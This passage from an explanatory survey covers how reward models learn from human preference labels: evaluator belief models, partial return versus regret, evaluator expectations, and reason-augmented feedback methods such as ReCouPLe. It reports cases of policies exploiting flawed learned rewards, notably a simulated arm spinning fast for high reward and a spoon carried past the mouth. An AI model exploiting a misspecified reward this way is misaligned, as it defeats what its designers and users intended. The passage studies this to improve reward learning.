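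Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the return function. A model is complete whenever the actual features of every trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believes are present in the various observations. Prior knowledge of the evaluator's values can make up for missing observations. In one example, a robot hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the scene only from below. Her feedback determines the return function if the algorithm knows that she values rotated and mirrored scenes equally, but not otherwise.

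A belief model can lead to the correct return function without being an exact copy of the evaluator's mind. Lang and Forré prove that it does so if it is complete and can represent every combination of return function and feedback that her true belief model allows. They say that such a model "covers" the true one.

They propose to build it from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, using the network's internal activity as the features. One version of the network would process the whole trajectory, and another would process the observation as the evaluator understands it. The algorithm would learn her values from the second version and apply them to the first. This requires her concepts and beliefs to be weighted sums of the network's features. Research on sparse autoencoders, which extract understandable features from language models in this way, gives this assumption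 some support.

The hard part is making a capable network misunderstand things the way the evaluator does. If she only lacks information, researchers can show the network only what she saw. If she also lacks expertise, they could instruct the network to think like a typical evaluator or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré, who present no experiments, call this the most speculative part of the proposal. An instruction may change what a network writes without changing its internal features, and an earlier version may not make the same mistakes as a human. Their main theory also assumes that the evaluator gives each observation a number. If she only compares observations, the guarantee requires the total strength of all features to be constant, which it usually isn't in such networks.

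The simplest version of the proposal changes the usual method only slightly. While the reward model learns from the labels, it receives the same video or log as the evaluator instead of the complete trajectory, so the algorithm no longer attributes her preference to details she couldn't see. Whether the reward model then judges complete trajectories correctly is an open question.

### How a supposed reason fills the gaps

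An evaluator has to get her beliefs about unseen events from somewhere. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues describe an evaluator who starts with beliefs about which policy the agent follows. After seeing the observation o, she believes in a trajectory τ with probability

B(τ | o) ∝ P(o | τ) × Σ B(π) P(τ | π)

B(π) is the probability she assigns to policy π beforehand, P(τ | π) is the probability that this policy produces the trajectory τ, and P(o | τ) is the probability that the trajectory looks like o. The sum runs over all the policies she considers. Lang and colleagues write about policies, but a belief about motives affects the calculation in the same way, because someone who thinks the hand is trying to grasp the ball will expect it to follow a policy that grasps balls.

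Suppose a clip shows the hand reaching the ball and blocking the view. An agent that is trying to grasp the ball holds it in 95% of such clips, and one that has learned only to put its hand in front of the ball holds it in 5%. Both kinds of agent produce such clips equally often. An evaluator who gives the first kind a probability of 0.9 assigns a grasp a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and the clip's apparent return is 3.88. For a second evaluator, who gives the first kind a probability of only 0.3, the probability of a grasp is 0.32 and the apparent return is −0.44. The two evaluators see the same clip and have the same preferences, but they disagree about whether the agent holds the ball because they disagree about why it acts.

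This kind of inference is often sound. The infants who saw a figure jump used its apparent goal to infer an obstacle behind a screen. But if the supposed reason is wrong, the inferred facts will probably be wrong too, and they may then seem to confirm the reason. The blocked view is equally likely with both kinds of agent, so it should leave the first evaluator's belief in the agent's good intentions at 0.9. If she later remembers seeing the hand grasp the ball, her belief will rise to 0.994 because she has counted her own assumption as evidence.

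An evaluator can make a similar mistake in CoinRun if a clip ends just before the agent reaches a coin in the middle of the level. If she thinks the agent wants the coin, she will assume the agent goes on to take it, and may prefer the clip for that reason. If the agent only moves right, her label rewards a run past the coin. An evaluator who thinks the agent only moves right may make the opposite mistake and reject a clip from an agent that was about to take the coin. A slightly longer clip would correct either evaluator, but more clips that end at the same point would not.

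## What a preference between two behaviours records

Even if a clip leaves nothing out, it may be unclear what the evaluator's label measures. Suppose she compares two clips of CoinRun, both from levels with a displaced coin and obstacles that move at random. In one, the figure takes a dangerous route towards the end wall, survives by luck and touches the coin on the way. In the other, the figure heads for the coin by the safest route but is hit by an obstacle. She prefers the second clip.

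If her label records the better outcome, the algorithm has to infer that being hit is worth more than the coin. If it records the better decisions, heading for the coin by the safe route was right and the hit was bad luck. Or she may have preferred the second agent because it seemed to be trying to get the coin, which is a judgement about its reason for acting. The label is the same in all three cases, so the reward the algorithm learns depends on which one its designer assumed.

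### Partial return and regret

Designers usually assume that labels record outcomes. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the evaluator compares the sums of the rewards in the two segments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and propose regret as an alternative. Regret measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. (Minimax-regret training applies the same idea to a whole level.)

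Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy could get from state s. If actions have certain results and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment that starts in s₀, collects the rewards r₀ to rₙ₋₁ and ends in sₙ is

regret = V\*(s₀) − (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V\*(sₙ))

This is the best return possible at the start, minus what the agent collected and the best it can still get. The evaluator prefers the segment with less regret, with probability

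P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments of two steps each both have a partial return of −2, but one contains only optimal actions and the other only suboptimal ones. Suppose both start five steps from the goal, so V\*(s₀) is −5. In the optimal segment, the agent walks towards the goal and ends three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the suboptimal segment, it walks away from the goal and ends seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. An evaluator who judges by partial return is indifferent between the segments, while one who judges by regret prefers the optimal segment with probability 0.98.

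The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In another example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape is penalised, so the first clip has the higher partial return. The first clip also has the higher regret, because the car's prospects have become much worse. The regret model therefore predicts a preference for the second clip.

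When results depend on chance, regret compares actions by their expected value:

regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning 9 or losing 10. The gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so it has a regret of 0.5 whether the agent wins or loses. An evaluator who judges by partial return almost always prefers a clip of the agent winning the gamble to a clip of it taking the safe option. An evaluator who judges by regret prefers the safe clip with probability 0.62.

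If the prize rises from 9 to 11, the gamble becomes the better choice. An error-free evaluator who judges by partial return still gives the same labels, as with the three prizes earlier. One who judges by regret switches from preferring the safe option to preferring the gamble, even in clips where the agent loses.

Partial return has another problem, which remains when evaluators make mistakes. When clips are the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect the labels, but it can change the best policy in a task that ends when the agent succeeds. For example, if the reward for each step towards a goal is 1 instead of -1, the agent gets the most reward by never reaching the goal.

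Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret labels, covering every pair of segments of a given length, are enough to determine which policies are optimal. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments contain exactly the optimal actions. However, the evaluator must recognise these actions, so she must already know much of what the agent is supposed to learn from her. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic when evaluators have little expertise.

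### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by building a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either ends the game. Most steps cost 1 or 2, depending on the road surface. Participants recruited online learned these values as amounts of money and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

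They scored each model by its average penalty per label, the same penalty used to fit a reward model. Guessing at even odds gives 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, so regret fitted better. The improvement is modest, since these penalties correspond to typical probabilities of 0.54 and 0.57 for the choice a person made. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, so they were considering more than the rewards inside the clip.

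The regret model also learned good reward functions from fewer labels. With enough data, both models led to nearly optimal driving, but the researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the partial-return model. Without these clips, the partial-return model's policies did worse than random driving.

The game cannot show whether people ignore luck, because no move's result depended on chance. In such a game, low regret is the same as a good outcome if the outcome includes the van's prospects at the end of the clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how they are asked.

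### Why a good decision can have the wrong reason

Regret is closer to a judgement of the agent than partial return is, because it gives no credit for luck. But it compares the agent's actions with the best ones available, regardless of why the agent chose them. On ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that only moves right can therefore have zero regret throughout training, as can an agent whose goal is the coin. The regret model predicts that the evaluator will be indifferent between them.

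If the agents differ in skill, an evaluator who compares their regret can prefer the wrong one. Suppose the agent that wants the coin is clumsy and has a regret of 2, while the agent that only moves right makes no mistakes. The evaluator will prefer the second agent with probability 0.88. She judges the decisions in the clip correctly, but regret labels can separate the two aims only in distinguishing situations.

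Now suppose she tries to judge the agent's aim and prefers the clumsy agent because she knows from other levels that it wants the coin. An algorithm that assumes regret would then have to treat the clumsy actions as better. If the clumsy agent hesitates before each jump, the learned reward may favour hesitating. Neither the partial-return model nor the regret model has a term for the agent's supposed aim, although aims clearly affect approval in other settings, as in the two-year-olds' judgements of unhelpful puppets.

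### What the evaluator expects the agent to do next

The regret model assumes that the agent will act optimally after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces this assumption with the evaluator's belief about what the agent can do. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for methods like that of Christiano and colleagues.) These beliefs are about the agent's future behaviour, unlike beliefs about events that the camera missed.

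In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Suppose the short road is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −100 if it falls, and the long road is worth 6. An evaluator who expects perfect driving values the short road at 10 and prefers it with probability 0.98. If she expects the car to fall one time in ten, the short road is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 to her, and she almost always prefers the long one. In either case, both clips may show flawless driving.

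In the belief-based model, a segment's score is the sum of its advantages under the policy π_b that the evaluator imagines:

score = Σ γᵗ [Q(sₜ, aₜ; π_b) − V(sₜ; π_b)]

Each term measures how much better the action is than what the imagined agent would do on average, assuming that agent takes over afterwards. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If π_b is the optimal policy, the score is the negative of the regret.

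Dandekar and colleagues argue that the evaluator should hold whichever belief leads her to give the labels that train the best policy. If she can give unlimited error-free labels and the agent can learn any policy, she should assume perfect behaviour. If the agent is limited, labels based on that assumption can teach it to take risks that only a better agent could handle. Dandekar and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) compared with the best one achievable. The proof assumes one-step clips, error-free labels and training that obeys every label. The limit is loose, since a misjudgement of 1 allows a loss of up to 100 when γ is 0.99.

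The experiment used a seven-by-seven grid where the agent received a reward of 200 for reaching the goal, −200 for falling off a cliff and −1 for each ordinary step. The agent moved at random with a fixed probability, which represented any limit on its abilities. A simulated evaluator labelled 100 trajectories, assuming either the correct probability or a wrong one. The table shows the average return after training.

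| Random moves the evaluator assumed | Actual: none | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Assuming a perfect agent worked poorly for the two clumsiest agents, which learned to walk too close to the cliffs. The accurate belief did better by 1.09 points at 50% random moves, but by only 0.37 at 30%, where the margins of error overlap slightly. At 10%, assuming perfection did better than the accurate belief. The largest losses came from underestimating a perfect agent. These results support telling evaluators about an agent's serious limitations, but they do not show that an accurate belief is always best.

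In their study with people, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a simulated car driving well and another group a car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of these to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only the answers given with extremely high confidence.

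People who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The crash video also led people to write comments about the car's abilities that GPT-4 rated as less favourable. This suggests that the video changed their beliefs about the car, but it may also have reminded them how bad a crash is, and so made them value caution more whatever they thought of the car. The experiment varied only the car's apparent competence, but an evaluator's belief about the car's goal could matter in the same way, because she would expect a car with a different goal to act differently after the clip.

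Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling evaluators about an agent's known limitations, or alternating between collecting labels and training while showing evaluators what the latest policy does. This would keep the evaluators' beliefs about the agent up to date, although the latest policy may still be worse than the final one.

### Changing how evaluators choose

A designer can try to influence people to follow a chosen preference model, rather than look for the model that fits them best. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate it, or only reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements by partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate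 outcomes", and to encourage judgements by regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making".

In one version of the game, tunnels carried the van to random places, so luck mattered. The researchers used this version to test a third model, the change in expected return, which adds the rewards in the clip to the change in the van's prospects. Unlike regret, it counts luck. To encourage people to judge this way, the researchers asked which path they would prefer "to start with".

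| Method | Target model | Labels closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
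| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

The comparisons in the last column come from reading performance curves by eye. Displaying the number worked well, but it requires knowing the true reward, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the different game because calculating regret tired people out. People without special training were also already closer to regret than to partial return, which left less room for improvement. The "to start with" question moved people significantly towards regret instead of its intended target.

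Labels that fit the model better did not always produce a better reward. Training people to use partial return made their labels much more predictable but led to worse driving policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse policies to the ambiguities that such labels leave in the reward. Training people to use regret improved the learned reward in the different game but did not bring their labels measurably closer to the regret model.

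Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the display experiment, which had about 40 per group. The significance tests compared individual labels, although each person gave about 50 and the same person's answers tend to be similar. The researchers also replaced people who failed the comprehension checks. In the first training experiment, this removed nine of 19 people from each of the untrained and partial-return groups, but only one of 11 from the regret group. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

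Such a procedure might create the preference it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change only how people express their preferences, not what they value. They could distinguish the two in the game because they had taught everyone the same rewards. In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's reward function in advance, so it would be hard to tell whether training had changed how she answers or what she values.

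The neutral question has the same problem, because an evaluator asked which path she prefers still has to choose a standard. Two people with the same values may choose different standards, and the algorithm will misinterpret at least one of them. A more specific question can reduce this confusion, as when a survey asks about last month's spending instead of spending in general. But it does harm if people answer it as asked and the designer treats their answers as overall judgements. Someone trained to judge by partial return should prefer the car that is about to hit the wall, and her label is useful only if the algorithm accounts for her ignoring what came next.

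Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting labels under several standards. Outcome labels would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret labels would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. None of their questions was about what the agent was trying to do.

### The reasons behind a preference

A label could measure exactly what the designer intended and still omit the evaluator's reasons for her choice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that this makes preferences a poor foundation for describing what people value. They call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option above another without describing either. Concepts such as honesty and helpfulness are "thick" because they both describe and evaluate an action. On their account, people construct preferences from reasons and thick values, so a ranking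 alone is a poor guide to what someone would want in a new situation.

They propose to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides. Suppose an evaluator gives one driving clip 4 points for safety and 1 for speed, and another clip 2 for safety and 4 for speed. She will prefer the first if a point of safety matters to her more than 1.5 times as much as a point of speed. The algorithm can infer this from her label if it knows that she is judging safety and speed. If the safer car is also red, the label fits a preference for red cars equally well.

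Sometimes a person cannot weigh her values against each other. She then has no preference between two options, but they are not equally good to her either, because slightly improving one would not make her prefer it. A reward function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and either two numbers are equal or one is larger. Experiments may also discard the evidence of such cases. Christiano and colleagues excluded pairs that evaluators declined to compare, and Knox and colleagues excluded the answer "can't tell", although people may also give such answers because a clip is confusing.

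A defender of reward learning could reply that values can be features of a reward function, and that varied comparisons will reveal their weights. A preference for red cars would show up once the safer car was blue. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this but object that many values are not simple features. Judging whether an action is helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person is trying to achieve and whether the action contributes to it. Weights also do not explain why a trade-off is justified, so a preference based on a mistake counts as much as one based on a good reason.

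Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection is strongest for assistants that work for a person over a long time and in many situations. They consider reward learning reasonable for narrow tasks, where people are usually willing to trade their values against each other. Labels in such tasks measure something limited, such as how well a robot achieves its goal, and should not guide behaviour elsewhere. In CoinRun, the evaluator's values are simple, and enough clips with displaced coins would show what she wants without explanation. Her reason for a preference is most informative when such clips are missing, so some methods ask her to state it along with the label.

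## Adding the evaluator's reason to the preference label

A reward model can predict nearly all of an evaluator's labels while relying on a spurious correlate instead of the feature that led to the preference. Researchers call this causal confusion, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the name "reward confusion" when it happens in reward learning. The reward itself is wrong in this case, unlike in CoinRun, where the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

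In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get behaviour of varying quality, they replaced some or all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. A program then compared every pair of 324 trajectories using the true reward, producing 52,326 labels. They fitted a reward model to these labels and trained a policy on it for a million steps.

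| Task | Test pairs predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the reward model gave the failed policies a higher return than the successful ones, so lack of training does not explain the failures. In Reacher, the failed policy folded up the arm and spun it very fast, which received a return of 45.0, while reaching for the target properly received 3.4. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the data, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. This weight did little harm on the test pairs, but the policy could raise the speed far beyond anything in them.

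Speed is a distractor feature in Reacher, meaning that the reward model receives it as input but it doesn't affect the true reward. The policy did better as Tien and colleagues removed more of these features. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because the reward model had misused a relevant feature. The spoon had nearly always approached from the front, so the model rewarded moving it further in that direction, and the robot carried it past the mouth and behind the person's head.

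Adding more labels did not reliably fix the problem either. Success in Reacher was 4% with 780 labels and 10% with 52,326. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues added labels in 50 rounds, each time on the latest policy's behaviour, and the problem remained. Larger datasets did mostly correct the learned reward in a running task where the true reward depends on essentially one feature.

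*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the evaluator always prefers the large red one. Suppose the reward model describes each box by one number for size and one for colour, and adds them with weights of 1. The large red box is (3, 2) and gets a reward of 5, while the small blue one is (1, −2) and gets −1. The model predicts the evaluator's choice with probability 0.998. If the colours are swapped, the large blue box gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the small red one gets 1 + 2 = 3, so the robot would pick the box that is too small.

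More comparisons of the same kind would not expose this error, but the evaluator could do so by adding "because it is larger".

### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people compare two clips of a simulated car and then asked which feature was most responsible for their preference. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. Their model of the answers assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference between the clips:

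P(f | θ) = exp(β θ_f |ΔΦ_f|) / Σ exp(β θᵢ |ΔΦᵢ|)

Here θ_f is the weight of feature f in the person's reward, ΔΦ_f is how much the clips differ in that feature, and β measures how reliably people answer. The algorithm multiplies this probability by the Bradley–Terry probability of the comparison and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability distribution over the weights.

In the box example, suppose the algorithm considers two rewards equally likely, one that counts only size and one that counts only colour. The boxes differ by 2 in size and by 4 in colour. The evaluator chooses the large red box with probability 0.88 under the size reward and 0.98 under the colour reward, so her choice alone lowers the probability of the size reward to 0.47. If she then gives size as her reason, and β is 1, that answer has a probability of 0.88 under the size reward and 0.02 under the colour reward, so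 the probability of the size reward rises to 0.98.

Basu and colleagues tested this with ten students who had at least a year of driving experience. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with the feature question, and the algorithm learned one reward from each set. In ten new road situations, the students then chose between cars driven by the two rewards, and they chose the one trained with feature questions 74% of the time. The second set contained up to twice as many answers, so it is not surprising that the algorithm learned more from it.

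In a pilot study, people seemed to compare clips more reliably when they were also asked the feature question, with an estimated reliability of 5.65, compared with 1.6 without it. Thinking about reasons may have helped, but Basu and colleagues point out that their algorithm also picked different clips in the two cases. With feature questions, it chose clips that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to compare.

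### Marking the steps that mattered

Feature questions require features that people can understand, which a robot's raw sensor readings often aren't. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, proposes that the evaluator mark the time steps in each clip that were important for her preference. The algorithm then checks whether the reward model relies on the same steps. It measures how strongly small changes in the input at each step would affect the model's output, a quantity known as saliency. The model incurs a penalty if its saliency does not match her marks, and another for high saliency overall, because people usually find only a few steps important. The total loss is

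L = L_preference + 0.25 × L_annotation + 0.23 × L_sparsity

Karalus tested the method on three simulated walking and hopping robots, with 700 comparisons and ten training runs per condition. With error-free labels, the annotations raised average performance during training in all three tasks, but the difference was conclusive only for the Hopper robot. Performance eventually reached the same level with or without them, so the benefit was faster learning. The annotations also helped significantly in several tests with simulated human errors.

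No people took part in these tests. A program compared the clips by their true reward, and the step marks came from a method that estimates which inputs influenced a previously trained policy. The marks therefore reflect what influenced that policy's actions, but a human evaluator might consider other steps important.

Marking steps can show when something important happened but not what it was. If the evaluator marks the step where the arm closes on the large red box, a reward model that relies on colour could match the marks perfectly even if the evaluator cared about size.

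### Comparing features one by one

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, collect more detail about features. In their main task, people choose between mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The evaluator says which mushroom she prefers overall, which she prefers in each feature, and which features were important for her choice. The algorithm fits the reward model to both kinds of preference:

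L = (1 − β) × L_overall + β × L_features

This β is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to reliability, and 0.5 worked best. The feature-level penalty applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each feature's reward separately, which is possible because the method assumes the overall reward is a weighted sum of feature rewards.

The algorithm also treats the features she does not mention as irrelevant to her choice. It swaps their values between the two options and adds the result as a new label. If she prefers the large red box to the small blue one because of its size, the algorithm adds a label preferring a large blue box to a small red one. The original comparisons had no pair like this to separate size from colour. When the algorithm fits the weights to both labels, the best weight for colour is zero, because any other weight improves one prediction and worsens the other by more.

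In simulations, the full method needed the fewest comparisons to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better than ordinary comparisons in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's written descriptions.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people in three groups of 12. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared their features, and the third did both and described what was important. The third group's answers produced the best reward models, again most clearly when few features mattered. The second group reported significantly more frustration than the first, but the third did not. This is odd, since the third group had the most to do, and with 12 people per group it may be due to chance.

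The researchers had given the participants scoring rules and trained them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so they could take the right reason from the rule and were not explaining their own tastes. The people who wrote the flight descriptions had also received a reward function to describe.

### How ReCouPLe uses a sentence

The method of Hwang and colleagues, called ReCouPLe, needs no list of features. The evaluator gives her reason, or rationale, as an ordinary sentence. A fixed language model, T5, converts the task description into a vector θ and the rationale into a vector ψ. (A vector is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow.) An encoder, the only part that learns, converts each trajectory into a vector φ of the same length. The reward is the dot product of φ and θ, which multiplies the matching entries and adds the results:

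r = φ · θ

The algorithm then splits φ into a part that lies along the rationale's direction and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

This also splits the reward into an aligned part, r∥ = φ∥ · θ, and an orthogonal part, r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. In the box example, both weights are 1, so θ = (1, 1). The rationale "because it is larger" points along the size axis, so ψ = (1, 0). The aligned rewards are 3 for the large red box and 1 for the small blue one. The orthogonal rewards, which come from colour, are 2 and −2.

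Training combines three losses. One of these, the reason loss, is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty calculated from the aligned rewards alone, so the model has to predict the evaluator's choice from size. The aligned rewards differ by 2, so the predicted probability of her choice is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13.

A consistency loss limits how much the rest of the trajectory can explain. In the equality variant, ReCouPLe-EC, it is the squared difference between the orthogonal rewards:

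L_eq = (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))² = (2 − (−2))² = 16

Training must bring the two colour values closer together to reduce this loss. When the colours are swapped, the original total reward favours the small red box by 3 to 1, while the aligned part favours the large blue one by 3 to 1. Once the colour values are equal, the total reward also favours the large box.

The inequality variant, ReCouPLe-IC, requires only that the aligned rewards differ by more than the orthogonal ones. If Δ∥ and Δ⊥ are these differences, in favour of the preferred option, the loss is the negative logarithm of

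S = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ∥ − Δ⊥)))

In the example, Δ∥ is 2 and Δ⊥ is 4, so S is 0.12 and the penalty is 2.13. S is also the reward model's probability that the large blue box is preferred to the small red one. The inequality loss therefore serves the same purpose as the swapped label of Peng and colleagues, but it swaps parts of the encoder's vectors instead of named features. ReCouPLe-IC also includes the ordinary penalty on the total reward. It penalises small differences less than the equality variant does. If the colour rewards differed by only 1, the equality loss would be 1 and the inequality penalty would be 0.31.

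The third loss, the ratio regulariser, applies when the aligned part makes up too much of the reward:

L_ratio = max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|) − α)

For the large red box, the aligned share is 3/5 = 0.6, so a limit of α = 0.5 would give a penalty of 0.1. Without a limit, the encoder could put all its information about a trajectory on the rationale's axis, and the split would no longer separate anything.

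The example assumes that the encoder puts size on the axis for "larger". The language model fixes the direction of this axis, but the encoder learns what to place on it. If it put colour there instead, the large red box might become (2, 3) and the small blue one (−2, 1). The aligned rewards would then be 2 and −2, the reason loss would fall from 0.13 to 0.02, and the equality loss from 16 to 4. Because both losses are lower for this wrong arrangement, training needs other evidence to correct it, such as a second task with the same rationale in which the larger box is blue.

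### Tests with swapped colours

Hwang and colleagues provided this kind of evidence in experiments with the robot simulator ManiSkill. They created four tasks in which a robot must pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for pushing and placing. They swapped the colours for the test. The reward model received either a numerical description of the scene, with 1,000 labelled pairs per task, or camera images, with 500 pairs per task.

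The baselines for ReCouPLe were ordinary preference learning, on one task or on several tasks together, and reason-feature preference, which adapts the method of Peng and colleagues. Reason-feature preference also trains the encoder to score the preferred trajectory higher along the rationale's axis, but it does not split the reward. The table gives the percentage of colour-swapped pairs for which the preferred trajectory got the higher reward, averaged over the tasks.

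| Method | Numbers, two tasks | Numbers, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels, each task alone | 68.5 | 80.6 | 38.9 | 32.3 |
| Ordinary labels, tasks together | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 70.5 |
| Reason-feature preference | 71.0 | 85.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 88.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 72.0 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 98.5 |

The advantage is large with images, where colour stands out and ordinary reward models often did worse than guessing. With numerical inputs and four tasks, ReCouPLe-EC is only 1.4 points ahead of learning from the same tasks without rationales, and ReCouPLe-IC is behind it. Hwang and colleagues attribute ReCouPLe-EC's lead to the design of the tasks, in which one reason explains every preference and little else that matters varies.

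The consistency loss appears to be essential. Removing it in the four-task version with numbers lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 74.5%, which is worse than using no rationales at all. So it was not enough to specify what the reward model should rely on; training also had to reduce its reliance on everything else.

ReCouPLe-EC did not need a rationale for every label. In the two-task version with numbers, it was correct on 82.0% of colour-swapped picking pairs when every label had a rationale, and on 78.3% when only a quarter did. Replacing the single rationale sentence with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy to 86.7%.

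A further test used Meta-World, another set of simulated robot tasks. When the robot had to push a puck to a goal, the preferred clips had blue backgrounds and the others had grey ones. When it had to push the puck around a wall, the colours were reversed. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, ordinary multi-task learning was right on 36.7% of pairs in the first task and 22.7% in the second. ReCouPLe-EC reached 71.3% and 76.0%, and ReCouPLe-IC reached 79.3% and 90.0%. The rationales in this test varied from pair to pair, which suits ReCouPLe-IC, the more lenient variant.

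In all these tests of causal confusion, the misleading colour changed sides between tasks, so the training data as a whole contained evidence against relying on colour. ReCouPLe made better use of that evidence than the other methods. The published results do not include ReCouPLe trained on a single task, which would be the closest match to the story of the red and blue boxes.

### Transfer to a new task

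A rationale such as "lifts puck cleanly" can apply to several tasks, so Hwang and colleagues also tested whether ReCouPLe could judge a task for which it had no labels. They trained it on 2,000 pairs from each of three Meta-World tasks: pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and carrying it past a wall. The new task was to carry the puck with no wall.

On this task, ReCouPLe-EC was right on 66.3% of pairs and ReCouPLe-IC on 62.7%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary multi-task learning and 55.3% for reason-feature preference. Guessing would give 50%. The improvement is encouraging but imprecisely measured, because the test had only 100 pairs and each figure has a standard error of about five points. On one of the training tasks, pushing around the wall, the two variants did worse than ordinary learning, scoring 84.3% and 82.3% compared with 89.3%.

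Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often in the new task. Across the Meta-World tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward model's accuracy under changed conditions and the success of the resulting policy. Tien and colleagues had found that accurate reward models can produce terrible policies, but they measured accuracy on familiar kinds of trajectory, and their policies were free to explore. Hwang and colleagues trained their policies on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which gave them less opportunity to discover something like the spinning arm.

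### Where the rationales came from

No person wrote a rationale for any particular preference in the ReCouPLe experiments. In the main ManiSkill tests, every pair came with the same sentence, which stated that the cube is larger. The task description also mentioned the larger cube.

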